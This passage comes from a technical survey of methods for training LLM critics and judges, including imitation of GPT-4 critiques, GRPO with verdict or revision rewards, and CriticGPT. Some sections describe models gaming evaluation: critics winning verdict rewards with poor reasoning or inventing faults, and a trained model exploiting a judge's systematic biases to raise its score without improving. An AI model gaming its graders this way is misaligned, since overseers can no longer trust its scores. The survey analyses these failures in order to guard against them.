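Pairwise comparison gave similar results. On AlignBench without references, CritiqueLLM gave the correct verdict in both orders of showing the responses for 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-4. On LLMEval, a set of comparisons that Ke and colleagues chose because it differed from the training data, both models scored about 51 per cent. That result is encouraging, but GPT-4's low score leaves little room for a gap.

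Training on explanations improved the student's verdicts. When the team trained it on scores and labels alone, its text-level correlation with a reference fell from 0.555 to 0.509, and its accuracy on pairs with a reference fell from 71 to 60 per cent. Ke and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In their printed example of a pairwise critique, however, CritiqueLLM gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. If the model usually writes in that order, the benefit must come from training, where the student learns from the explanations which features of an answer the label depends on. This would also fit with the earlier finding that asking GPT-4 for an explanation can lower its accuracy, since that finding concerns writing explanations rather than learning from them.

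One of the printed examples shows what such training can do well. The task was to expand a line of Chinese verse about withered vines, old trees and crows into a paragraph that conveys loneliness. The answer is bleak until its last lines, where the narrator decides that solitude teaches strength. A human rater gave it 3 out of 5. ChatGPT gave it 8 out of 10 and GPT-4 gave it 9, and neither critique mentioned the ending. CritiqueLLM gave it 7 out of 10, and its critique noted that the hopeful ending weakens the mood the user asked for. Ke and colleagues picked the example, so it doesn't show how the critic usually performs. Noticing the problem with the ending requires attention to the request but no special knowledge, so one would expect a small student model to do well at it.

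Ke and colleagues also tested whether the critiques led to better answers. They gave ChatGPT a critique of each of its answers to AlignBench questions, had it revise the answers, and asked GPT-4 to score the results on a 10-point scale. CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the average from 6.39 to 6.53, almost as much as GPT-4's critiques, which raised it to 6.55. ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers lowered it to 6.30.

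The average hides some losses. After revision with CritiqueLLM's critiques, scores fell from 5.32 to 5.14 in logical reasoning, from 6.16 to 6.00 in mathematics and from 6.00 to 5.32 in advanced Chinese understanding. Ke and colleagues examined the failures and found critiques that misjudged the reasoning in the answers. However, the samples seem to have been small. The averages fit 22 logic questions and 25 mathematics questions, which would make the fall in mathematics four points in total. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logical reasoning score more, to 4.45, so CritiqueLLM may have learned some of this weakness from GPT-4.

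### Custom criteria and a second format

CritiqueLLM always judges by the dimensions it learned in training, such as factual correctness and creativity, so a user cannot simply ask it whether an answer suits a seven-year-old. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this restriction in *Prometheus* by giving every training example its own rubric.

Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each describing a criterion and what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 questions to suit each rubric. For every question, it then wrote five answers, one meant to deserve each score, along with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 examples, with a sixth answer to each question as the reference. Kim and colleagues used them to fine-tune the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

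The method produces equal numbers of examples for each score, so the student cannot do well by always guessing a common score. But the score in each example is the one GPT-4 was aiming for, and an answer that GPT-4 writes badly on purpose may not resemble a weak model's mistakes. On new examples made by the same procedure, the 13B critic's scores correlated at 0.86 with the intended scores. On real chatbots' answers to three existing sets of questions, its scores correlated at only about 0.47 with GPT-4's. Kim and colleagues suggest the cause may be the style of the questions, which were long and detailed in training and short in the existing sets.

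Kim and colleagues' best-known result comes from 45 answers, each with a different rubric, that people also scored. Prometheus's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.897, and GPT-4's at 0.882. Both critics had a reference answer, which again matters a lot. When the 7B version was trained without references, its correlation on new examples of the kind it was trained on fell from 0.86 to 0.64.

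Prometheus could grade answers but had no training in comparing them. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) added that ability in *Prometheus 2*. They formed all ten possible pairs from the five answers to each question in the earlier dataset and used the existing scores to pick the winners. GPT-4 wrote new feedback on the similarities and differences between the answers in each pair. This gave 200,000 comparisons.

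The obvious next step was to train one model on both datasets, but this worked poorly. The team got better results by training two copies of the same base model, one to grade and one to compare, and then merging their weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the final critic is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two copies:

θ_final = α θ_grade + (1 − α) θ_compare

The released critics use a variant of this formula. With Mixtral 8x7B as the base model, the results were as follows.

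| Training | Grading: mean correlation with GPT-4's scores | Comparing: mean agreement with people, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Grading only | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Comparing only | – | 75.4 |
| Both in one model | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Two models, merged | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Averaging models can help just by smoothing out their errors, so the team also merged pairs of critics that had learned the same format from different random starting points. These merged critics did slightly worse than single ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining two kinds of practice. Kim and colleagues say they cannot explain why merging provides this benefit and joint training does not.

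Merging narrowed the gap between the open critic and GPT-4 but did not close it. On FLASK, a set of answers that people had scored on qualities such as logical thinking, the best Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with the human scores, compared with 0.449 for the best earlier Prometheus model and 0.679 for GPT-4. Users can write their own criteria for Prometheus 2, but it can only grade from 1 to 5 or pick one of two answers. It cannot use a 10-point scale or a checklist, whereas GPT-4 can use either if the prompt tells it to.

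### Human labels and several teachers

All these critics learned from one teacher, whereas Google's FLAMe models learned from human judgments. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) describes training them on more than 5 million judgments from public datasets, covering over 100 tasks and rewritten in a common format. The models beat all the popular commercial judges in the comparison on 8 of 12 benchmarks and showed less bias on a separate test. This is the strongest evidence here that training can beat prompting, but it only partly supports the case for imitation, since the labels did not come from a stronger model. Public datasets of human judgments also consist mostly of scores and choices, which can teach a model to judge more easily than to explain. A later project, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, took a similar approach with 2.5 million examples concentrated on reasoning, including checks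 of single steps in a solution.

Others kept written critiques but took them from several models. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, argue that critiques from a single model contain mistakes, which the student also learns. Their method, MultiCritique, starts with 32,100 answers of low, medium and high quality. For each answer, GPT-4 first writes a task description, a set of criteria and, except in mathematics and coding, a reference answer. GPT-4 and three other models then critique the answer separately. Each critique is a list of faults, with a location, description, suggested correction, criterion and severity for each. GPT-4 sorts the entries into seven quality categories and combines the good ones into a final critique.

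Combining critiques from several models helped only a little. Lan and colleagues trained one copy of a 7B model on the combined critiques and another on GPT-4's alone. GPT-4 gave the first copy's critiques 5.17 out of 10 and the second's 5.07. The first copy's critiques were somewhat more useful to other models revising their own answers to mathematics and coding problems. With those critiques, 20.9 per cent of the revisions were correct, compared with 18.4 per cent with the second copy's.

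The preparation seems to have mattered more. The student trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored well above the 4.42 that the same 7B model reached with the best of three older datasets. GPT-4 wrote those datasets too, although the training set-ups may have differed. In a separate test, removing the task description, criteria and reference from the training data lowered the score from 5.71 to 5.12. GPT-4 also selects which faults to keep, which limits what the other three models can add. If one of them finds a real fault that GPT-4 does not recognise, GPT-4 will probably discard it.

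*Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas on a larger scale. Leng and colleagues built about 947,000 examples in Chinese and English, including both grades and comparisons, with separate criteria for each question. Two models, GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5, critiqued every answer. The researchers kept an example only if the two gave the same score, then picked one of the two critiques at random. A third model checked that the critique supported the score. Some training examples left out the criteria or the reference, so that the critic would learn to work with whatever a user provides. The researchers also added 300,000 ordinary instruction-following examples so that the critic wouldn't forget how to follow instructions.

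Training raised the average consistent accuracy of the student, Qwen2.5-7B, from 50.9 to 65.7 per cent on six sets of comparisons. GPT-4o mini, a small hosted model, scored about the same, at 65.1 per cent. Filtering the data and using separate criteria for each question contributed to the gain. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent with the same amount of unfiltered data, and 63.4 per cent with one set of criteria per task type.

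Praetor's critiques also helped other models revise their answers. Three small chatbots improved by an average of 0.22 to 0.31 points on a 5-point scale. They gained less in coding, mathematics and reasoning than in other tasks, and the weakest chatbot got worse at mathematics. Leng and colleagues found that some critiques of complex problems were unhelpful or misleading. Ke and colleagues had already reported similar results with a different teacher and about 4% as many examples.

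### What imitation cannot supply

The training objective itself explains why more examples do not remove this weakness. If the teacher's critiques follow a probability distribution p_T, the expected loss for the student is

H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_θ).

The first term measures how varied the teacher's critiques are, and the student cannot change it. The second measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are the same. A student with the lowest possible loss therefore writes what the teacher would have written, including its mistakes. If the teacher's critique misses a fault, a student critique that includes the fault has a higher loss than one that also misses it.

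Several results seem to contradict this. In the first Prometheus study, nine crowd workers compared critiques, and those who saw Prometheus's feedback beside GPT-4's preferred Prometheus's 58.6 per cent of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly because it was too general, and Prometheus's mostly because it was too critical. The test had no coding or mathematics questions, where a critique can be specific and plainly wrong. Kim and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for detailed feedback on a stated score when they made the training data, so Prometheus learned from GPT-4 at its most specific. It may have become more consistently direct than GPT-4 without becoming more accurate.

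Praetor also beat one of its teachers, GLM-4-Air, whose average consistent accuracy on the six sets was 59.3 per cent, 6.4 points below Praetor's. The labels of two sets came partly from DeepSeek-V2.5, the other teacher, which could favour the student, but Praetor was still 4.5 points ahead on the remaining four. Most of the lead came from training on each pair in both orders. When Leng and colleagues left out the reversed pairs, Praetor's average fell to 60.7 per cent, only 1.4 points above GLM-4-Air's. Reversed pairs teach the student to give the same verdict in either order, which the teacher does not reliably do, but this requires no new insight into the answers.

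Filtering and combining critiques work in a similar way, since they can remove errors that vary from one critique to the next but not errors that every critique shares. Suppose each of two teachers independently overlooks a certain kind of fault 20 per cent of the time. At least one of them will mention it in

1 − 0.2² = 0.96

of cases, so a student trained on their combined critiques could do better than either. If both teachers always overlook another kind of fault, the combined critiques never mention it, and the agreement between the teachers makes the faulty answer look sound. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain biases from the models that produced it, and that they have no good way to find them.

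To learn about such faults, a student needs information from a source other than the teacher's opinion. Lan and colleagues partly provided this in a second stage of training. They paired critiques of the same answer, with GPT-4 judging which was better, and had four small models revise the answer eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 preferred led to better revisions, which for mathematics problems meant more correct final answers. Reinforcement learning on these pairs raised the score for the student's critiques from 5.71 to 6.07, but the share of correct revisions in mathematics and coding stayed at about 19 per cent.

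## The case for training a critic on outcomes

Training a critic to imitate a teacher penalises it for naming faults the teacher missed, so some developers let the critic write its own critiques and reward the ones that prove right or useful.

Training a critic on outcomes requires a result that someone can check. With a verdict reward, the critic compares two answers and receives 1 for choosing the one the developers know is better, and 0 otherwise. With a revision reward, a second model rewrites the answer after reading the critique, and the critic receives 1 if the new version is correct, for instance if a program now passes its tests. Neither reward depends on the critique's wording, so the critic is free to find its own way of judging, but neither measures whether each statement in the critique is true.

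### Comparing critiques of the same answer

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question almost any critique earns it, and on a very hard one none does. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind most of the critics in this section, deals with this by having the critic write several critiques of the same answer and comparing their rewards. If a group of critiques has rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of critique i is

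A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the file-opening function from the first section, and another model revises the function after reading each one. Hidden tests check that each revision opens an ordinary file in `/safedir` and rejects both `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` and a link that leads outside the directory.

| Critique | Revised function | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
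| A: "Resolve links first, then compare whole directory names." | Passes every test | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: "`/safedir_old` gets through. Compare whole directory names." | Fails the link test | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: "Security could be improved." | Fails two tests | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: "Close the file before returning it." | Returns a file that nobody can read | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and the others' is −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of critique A more likely and those of the other three less likely. To keep each step small, the method compares the new probability of a critique with its old one. If ρ_i is the ratio between them, training maximises the average of

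min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i),

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from critique A once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the critic drifts away from the model it started as.

If all four critiques had succeeded, or all had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the critic would learn nothing from the group. The most useful training examples are therefore answers that the critic handles well only some of the time. Every part of a critique also gets the same advantage. B identifies a real fault, but it gets the same negative advantage as the empty remark in C. If A had also included a complaint about a nonexistent memory leak, and the reviser had ignored it, training would have reinforced that complaint along with the rest of the critique.

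### Rewarding the right verdict

Meta's J1 critics are trained only on rewards for their verdicts. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 pairs of answers, none of which needed a human label. For the 5,000 pairs from maths problems, the worse answer was one that didn't reach the known solution. The other 17,000 pairs came from ordinary chatbot requests, which have no known solution, so a model wrote an altered version of each request and answered that instead, much as Zeng and colleagues did for part of LLMBar. The answer to the altered request is treated as the worse one, which is reasonable but may not always be correct.

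The prompt instructed the critic to think before giving its verdict but did not specify how. During training, the critic learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and check the two answers against it. This is useful because the imitation-trained critics in the previous section did much worse without a reference answer.

The table compares the larger J1 critic with other models on JudgeBench and PPE. One part of PPE uses questions with objectively correct answers, and another uses votes from Chatbot Arena.

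| Per cent | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | PPE, correctness | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 48.6 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 46.0 | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1 70B | 60.0 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 68.9 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

J1 gained 11.4 points on JudgeBench over the model it started from, but almost nothing on human preference. Its training pairs differ in whether an answer is correct or follows the request, so it gets little practice with the finer differences that people vote on. There may also be little room to improve, since even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, was only about two points better.

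The EvalPlanner row is the most informative comparison. That critic learned from the same pairs as J1, but through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse outputs. J1 scored 3.4 points higher on JudgeBench, which suggests that it helps to have the critic make fresh attempts as it improves. The model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did badly on JudgeBench, but it had learned to solve problems in general, so its score is weak evidence of how well critics that copy critiques would do.

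Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to make the 8-billion-parameter version less sensitive to the order of the answers. Rewarding the critic only when it was right in both orders raised its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent, but it still reversed its verdict on 26 per cent of pairs. A critic that scored each answer separately reached 57.7 per cent. Its reward was 1 when the two scores ranked the pair correctly, so the team needed no examples of correct scores. The advantage comes mainly from the format, since the untrained model showed a similar gap, with 46.3 per cent when scoring answers separately and 32.3 per cent when comparing them. At 70 billion parameters, the two formats tied on JudgeBench.

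DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question, meaning the criteria that matter for that request, then uses them to critique the answers and score each from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether principles help. On a set of hard chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1 per cent with no principles and 75.9 with its own. It rose to 77.8 when the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy rose from 59.1 per cent with no principles to 68.0 with the filtered ones. Principles therefore help if they are the right ones, and a model can be trained with a reward to write them.

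Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote several evaluations of each set of answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the evaluations that matched the known preference. They left out questions it always got right. For questions it kept getting wrong, they told it which answer was best and then asked for an evaluation. Some of the resulting critiques skipped the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks. This supports the worry about CritiqueLLM's training data, where GPT-4 also wrote critiques using information the student would not have. In the second stage, GRPO rewarded the critic with +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

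The finished critic, built on Gemma 2 27B, averaged 69.9 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Without principles it reached 67.5. When it evaluated each question 32 times, and a second model picked the 16 most trustworthy evaluations to add together, the average rose to 72.8. Repeating the evaluation helps because each one starts from different principles, but it also multiplies the computation required.

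DeepSeek-GRM did poorly on the correctness part of PPE, where J1 was strong. It scored 59.8 per cent, while a model with the same base that gave only a score, with no text, reached 66.7. Whitehouse and colleagues note that J1 70B beats DeepSeek-GRM by 7.4 points on PPE as a whole after training on a tenth as many pairs. But J1's base model, Llama 3.3 70B, was already 3.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-GRM before that training, so about half of the lead comes from the base model.

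### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A choice between two answers is easy to get right by luck. A critic can call a solution wrong because of a step that is fine, overlook the real error, and still earn the full verdict reward. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is correct. The verdict was correct for 81.3 per cent of the critiques, but about a third of those, or 26.0 per cent of all critiques, had poor content.

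They also report that people rated 68 per cent of the critiques with correct verdicts as good, and 78 per cent of those with wrong verdicts. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign here that a correct verdict makes a good critique more likely. The J1 and DeepSeek-GRM results measure only verdicts, so they don't show whether anyone would learn much from reading the critiques.

Tang and colleagues propose scoring a critique by the correction it produces. They built a benchmark to do this from eight sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, in which the same model writes the critique and then the corrected solution. A model can still score well without a good critique if it ignores the original solution and solves the problem afresh. The team adjusted the prompt and added a check to catch this. Of the models they highlight, only OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini improved its own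 solutions by critiquing them.

### Rewarding better revisions

The same idea works as a training signal. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called CTRL to competitive programming, where tests show whether a program is correct. The critic, an open-weight model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second copy of the same model revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test. The critic never sees the tests, so it can work on problems that have none.

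At first, the critic wrote too few useful critiques to learn much from the reward, so the team began with imitation. They ran each program, showed the critic the results, and had it write a critique. They then trained it to produce the same critique without seeing the results. After that, they trained it with GRPO on 18,820 problems. They had also tried an older method that trains a second network to predict each critique's reward, but the predictions were too noisy.

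The next table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard problems. Each figure is a percentage of all the problems, and the untrained Qwen model wrote and revised all the programs.

| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
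| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's critiques repaired slightly more programs than CTRL's, but CTRL came out ahead because its critiques broke only about 11 per cent of the programs that were already correct, compared with about 26 per cent for GPT-4o's. After the first stage of training alone, CTRL's critic broke 38 per cent. It had learned to imitate a critic that has seen the test results, including its confident corrections, but could not yet tell when a program needed no correction. The revision reward penalises critiques that break correct programs.

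Because CTRL's critiques rarely break working programs, they can be used over several rounds of revision. After five rounds, 16.24 per cent of problems were solved with CTRL's critiques, compared with 12.48 per cent with GPT-4o's. CTRL could also help a stronger programmer. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, one round of CTRL's critiques raised its score on CodeContests from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to only 20.97. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, CTRL's critiques were less useful than those of the untrained Qwen model. GPT-4o solved 33.39 per cent of the problems with CTRL's critiques and 35.36 per cent with Qwen's.

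Xie and colleagues also tested the critic on JudgeBench, whose questions cover general knowledge, reasoning and maths as well as code. It picked the correct answer in 64.3 per cent of pairs, which they describe as competitive with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (J1's 60.0 per cent is consistent accuracy, a stricter measure; J1 70B averages about 71 per cent by ordinary accuracy.) This is a respectable score for a critic trained only on code, but the revision reward may have contributed little to it. On CodeContests, the first stage of training raised a combined measure of how well the critic recognised passing and failing programs from 61.2 to 68.6. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised it only to 69.1 and mostly improved the critic's advice.

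### Critiques of work that no test can check

Open-ended writing, such as a short story, has no tests to pass, so the reward for revising it has to come from a judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first studied what makes a critique useful to the model that revises, which they call the actor. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated higher, but these did not reliably lead to better revisions. Larger actors benefited more from the same critique. A sound critique can still ask for a change that a small model cannot make.

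The reward, TAIScore, is therefore based on the whole exchange. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, receives the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It scores the exchange from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique and whether that aspect of the answer improved. The critic and the actor are both Qwen3-8B. The critic trains with GRPO, which compares four critiques of each answer, and the actor then trains with DPO to prefer its successful revisions to its first attempts. In the full method, the two take turns training for three rounds so that the critic keeps up with the actor's weaknesses as they change.

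| Source of the critique | Gain from one revision | Actor's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 | – |
| TAIScore critique of a different answer | 0.55 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 1.49 | 75.41 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | 1.90 | 75.18 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic rewarded by TAIScore | 2.78 | 75.96 |
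| The same, trained in turns with the actor | – | 76.72 |

These are scores on WritingBench, a writing benchmark on which the actor started at 72.33. The first column shows that a control without critiques matters, because the actor gained nearly a point just from a second try. Beyond that gain, the untrained 120B critic's advice added about half a point and the trained 8B critic's about 1.8. After the actor had trained, the gap between the two critics was much smaller, and the actor got most of its improvement over 72.33 with the untrained critic too.

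The critic probably did more than learn gpt-oss-120B's preferences, although that model supplied its reward. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore critiques for 200 prompts, its top-scored critique matched gpt-oss-120B's 89.5 per cent of the time. Three students also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing their source. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with TAIScore to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 35 prompts, and the reverse on 7. They also preferred the version trained in turns to the ordinary TAIScore version by 36 to 5. The sample of prompts is small, but both margins are wide.

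The study also gives a reason for caution about using one trained critic with every actor. The 8B actor's final score was 75.08 with a critic trained to help Qwen3-4B instead, and 74.62 with one trained to help Llama 3.2 3B. Both scores are higher than with no critic, but lower than with the untrained gpt-oss-120B.

### Learning from real tasks

Programmers who use a coding agent leave plenty of evidence of whether it helped, but little of it is labelled. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided conversations with the OpenHands coding agent into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished. They could link about 6 per cent of the segments to a proposed change that the project had accepted or rejected. For about 4 per cent, they could calculate code survival, the share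 of the segment's new or altered lines that remained in the final accepted version.

To use the segments without a known outcome, the researchers defined 24 features visible in the conversation itself, such as insufficient testing, a misunderstood request or a frustrated user. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment for these features without seeing the outcome. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the features and, where known, the outcome. It gives probabilities and writes no critique, so it is strictly a judge. Combining the two kinds of training data is a practical compromise, since real outcomes define success but are missing for some segments, where the model can only learn to imitate o3.

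The team tested it on 148 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, all of which the agent had solved in some of its eight attempts but not others. Picking an attempt at random succeeds 57.9 per cent of the time. A judge trained only on code survival picked a successful attempt for 63.6 per cent of the tasks, and adding the 24 features raised this to 73.8 per cent. The features also made the judge's performance depend less on which model ran the agent. With four attempts to choose from, the judge without the features beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random choice with Claude Opus 4.5. With the features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 points with Opus.

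Judges trained only on benchmark tasks did not recognise success in real work. When one such judge had to tell a segment whose code survived from one whose code did not, it was right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best judge trained on real conversations was right 69 per cent of the time when Wang and colleagues counted only complete survival as success, but only 54 per cent when they counted anything above half.

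Benchmarks with a clear end result allow a more direct way to train a critic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) describes Caddie, which trains a critic to advise an agent in the middle of a task. During training, the agent is interrupted at a random step and the critic writes 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues once from that point with each piece of advice, which earns a reward if the agent succeeds. Nobody has to decide whether any single step was a mistake, which is often unclear when an agent is still exploring.

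On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a Qwen3-4B agent succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time alone and 46.9 per cent with a Caddie critic of the same size. Its success rate was 23.3 per cent with an untrained Qwen3-4B critic and 29.1 per cent with Kimi K3, a much larger model prompted to give advice. Training the agent itself on the task worked about as well as adding the Caddie critic, raising its success rate to 49.7 per cent. Adding a critic trained for that improved agent raised the rate further, to 63.6 per cent.

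The critic also helped three agents it had never worked with. Its advice raised Kimi K3's own success rate on the same questions from 38.6 to 51.0 per cent. All the agents had a fairly short text limit, so some of the gain may come from advice to stop searching and answer. When agents had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, the gains for the three agents shrank to between 0.8 and 6.2 percentage points.

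Polezhaev and colleagues then tested the critics on tasks unlike MuSiQue. The critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.3 to 58.1 per cent in simulated retail customer service and from 74.4 to 78.1 per cent in airline customer service. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web searches, the rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.8 per cent. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same agent's DeepDive success rate to 44.5 per cent. Agent-RRM, a critic trained on a teacher's critiques, lowered the agent's success rate in airline service from 74.4 to 49.4 per cent, but its developers had designed it to comment on finished attempts, so using it for mid-task advice was not a fair test.

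Caddie suits tasks in which the agent must still gather information. On a self-contained maths problem, the critic earns the most reward by solving the problem itself and telling the agent what to write. It then stops acting as a critic, and its advice would be of little use to a stronger agent. The method also needs an environment that can return to the same point 16 times, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible with real customers.

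### Invented faults

Revision rewards discourage false criticism only when it does damage. Suppose that a critic is considering a speculative complaint that is right one time in ten. When it is right, the revision repairs a program that would otherwise have failed. When it is wrong, the program was fine, and the reviser breaks it 5 per cent of the time. Making the complaint changes the expected reward by

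0.10 − 0.90 × 0.05 = +0.055.

Training will therefore encourage the critic to make this complaint, even though it would waste the time of nine out of ten people who read it. CTRL's low rate of broken programs shows that its critic learned to avoid harmful false alarms, but not how many harmless ones it still raised.

OpenAI involved people in training CriticGPT (2024) to deal with the problem of critics inventing faults. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained the critic, a GPT-4 model, to score well with it. McAleese and colleagues found that unaltered code worked less well for training, partly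 because the contractors agreed less about which critique was best.

On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to those of paid contractors in 63 per cent of cases. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training to match CriticGPT's detection of inserted bugs. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

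Training did not remove the tradeoff between catching more bugs and inventing more, but it gave the developers a way to choose a point on it. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised.

If one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, and another scores 1.4 and criticises six, the choice between them depends on m, the amount added to the score for each passage criticised. The shorter critique wins by 2.3 to 2.0 when m = 0.1, and the longer one wins by 3.2 to 2.9 when m = 0.3. A team checking code for a bank might accept the extra false alarms that come with a higher m, while a team reviewing a prototype would set m lower. Having a person edit the critique reduced false alarms more directly. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of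 them, and together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while reporting fewer that did not exist.

### Accurate judgments and useful ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that a better judge is not always a better source of rewards. They used prompted judges to check medical and scientific answers against rubrics, trained small models on the results with GRPO, and graded those models with gpt-oss-120B. They then changed how the judge reported its decisions.

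In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. In all four settings with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings matched the majority opinion of three stronger models less often than true-or-false marks did. Yet the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight tests. This can happen because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of answers, and coarse marks produce many ties. If eight answers get rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. A slightly less accurate judge that separates those answers can provide more training signal. However, the gains were small, and the judge and the final grader came from the same family of models, so they may share some preferences.

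Another comparison had the judge write its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings, and the benefit was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead its own verdict, which fits what Zeng and colleagues saw in GPT-4. Critiques written after the verdict also supported it more consistently, as one would expect when a critique serves to justify a decision already made.

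Whatever form the judgments take, a model that trains against them for long enough can raise its score without getting better. A judge's score is partly the quality of the answer and partly the judge's error, and training rewards both. The balance also shifts as training goes on. Suppose that the answers in a group differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Quality then accounts for

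0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.20

of the variation in scores. Once the model has improved and its answers differ by only 0.2 points, the share is about 0.04. Random errors merely slow the training down at that stage. A systematic error, such as a weakness for long answers or confident claims, is something the model can learn.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the model slower to exploit the judge's mistakes. Real tests are harder to game than a judge, though a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. Developers can also have a second grader, preferably human, score the outputs, and keep those scores out of training. If the judge's scores keep rising and the second grader's do not, the model has begun to learn the judge's mistakes.

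## Whether trained critics carry over to new tasks, criteria and models

Most of the good results for trained critics come from tests that resemble their training data, but people who adopt these critics will eventually want to use them on something else. If a team trains a critic to score the security of programs like the file-opening function in the first section, at least five things can change after training.

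| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The evaluation format | The critic learned to score single programs and now has to choose between two |
| The task | It learned from programs and now has to judge summaries |
| The evaluation dimension | It learned to judge security and now has to judge clarity |
| The question | It learned from the `/safedir` task and now sees a function that deletes old files |
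| The model that wrote the answer | It learned from ChatGPT's programs and now sees those of a newer model |

These changes often come together, but a critic can cope with one and fail at another.

### Four early judges outside their own tests

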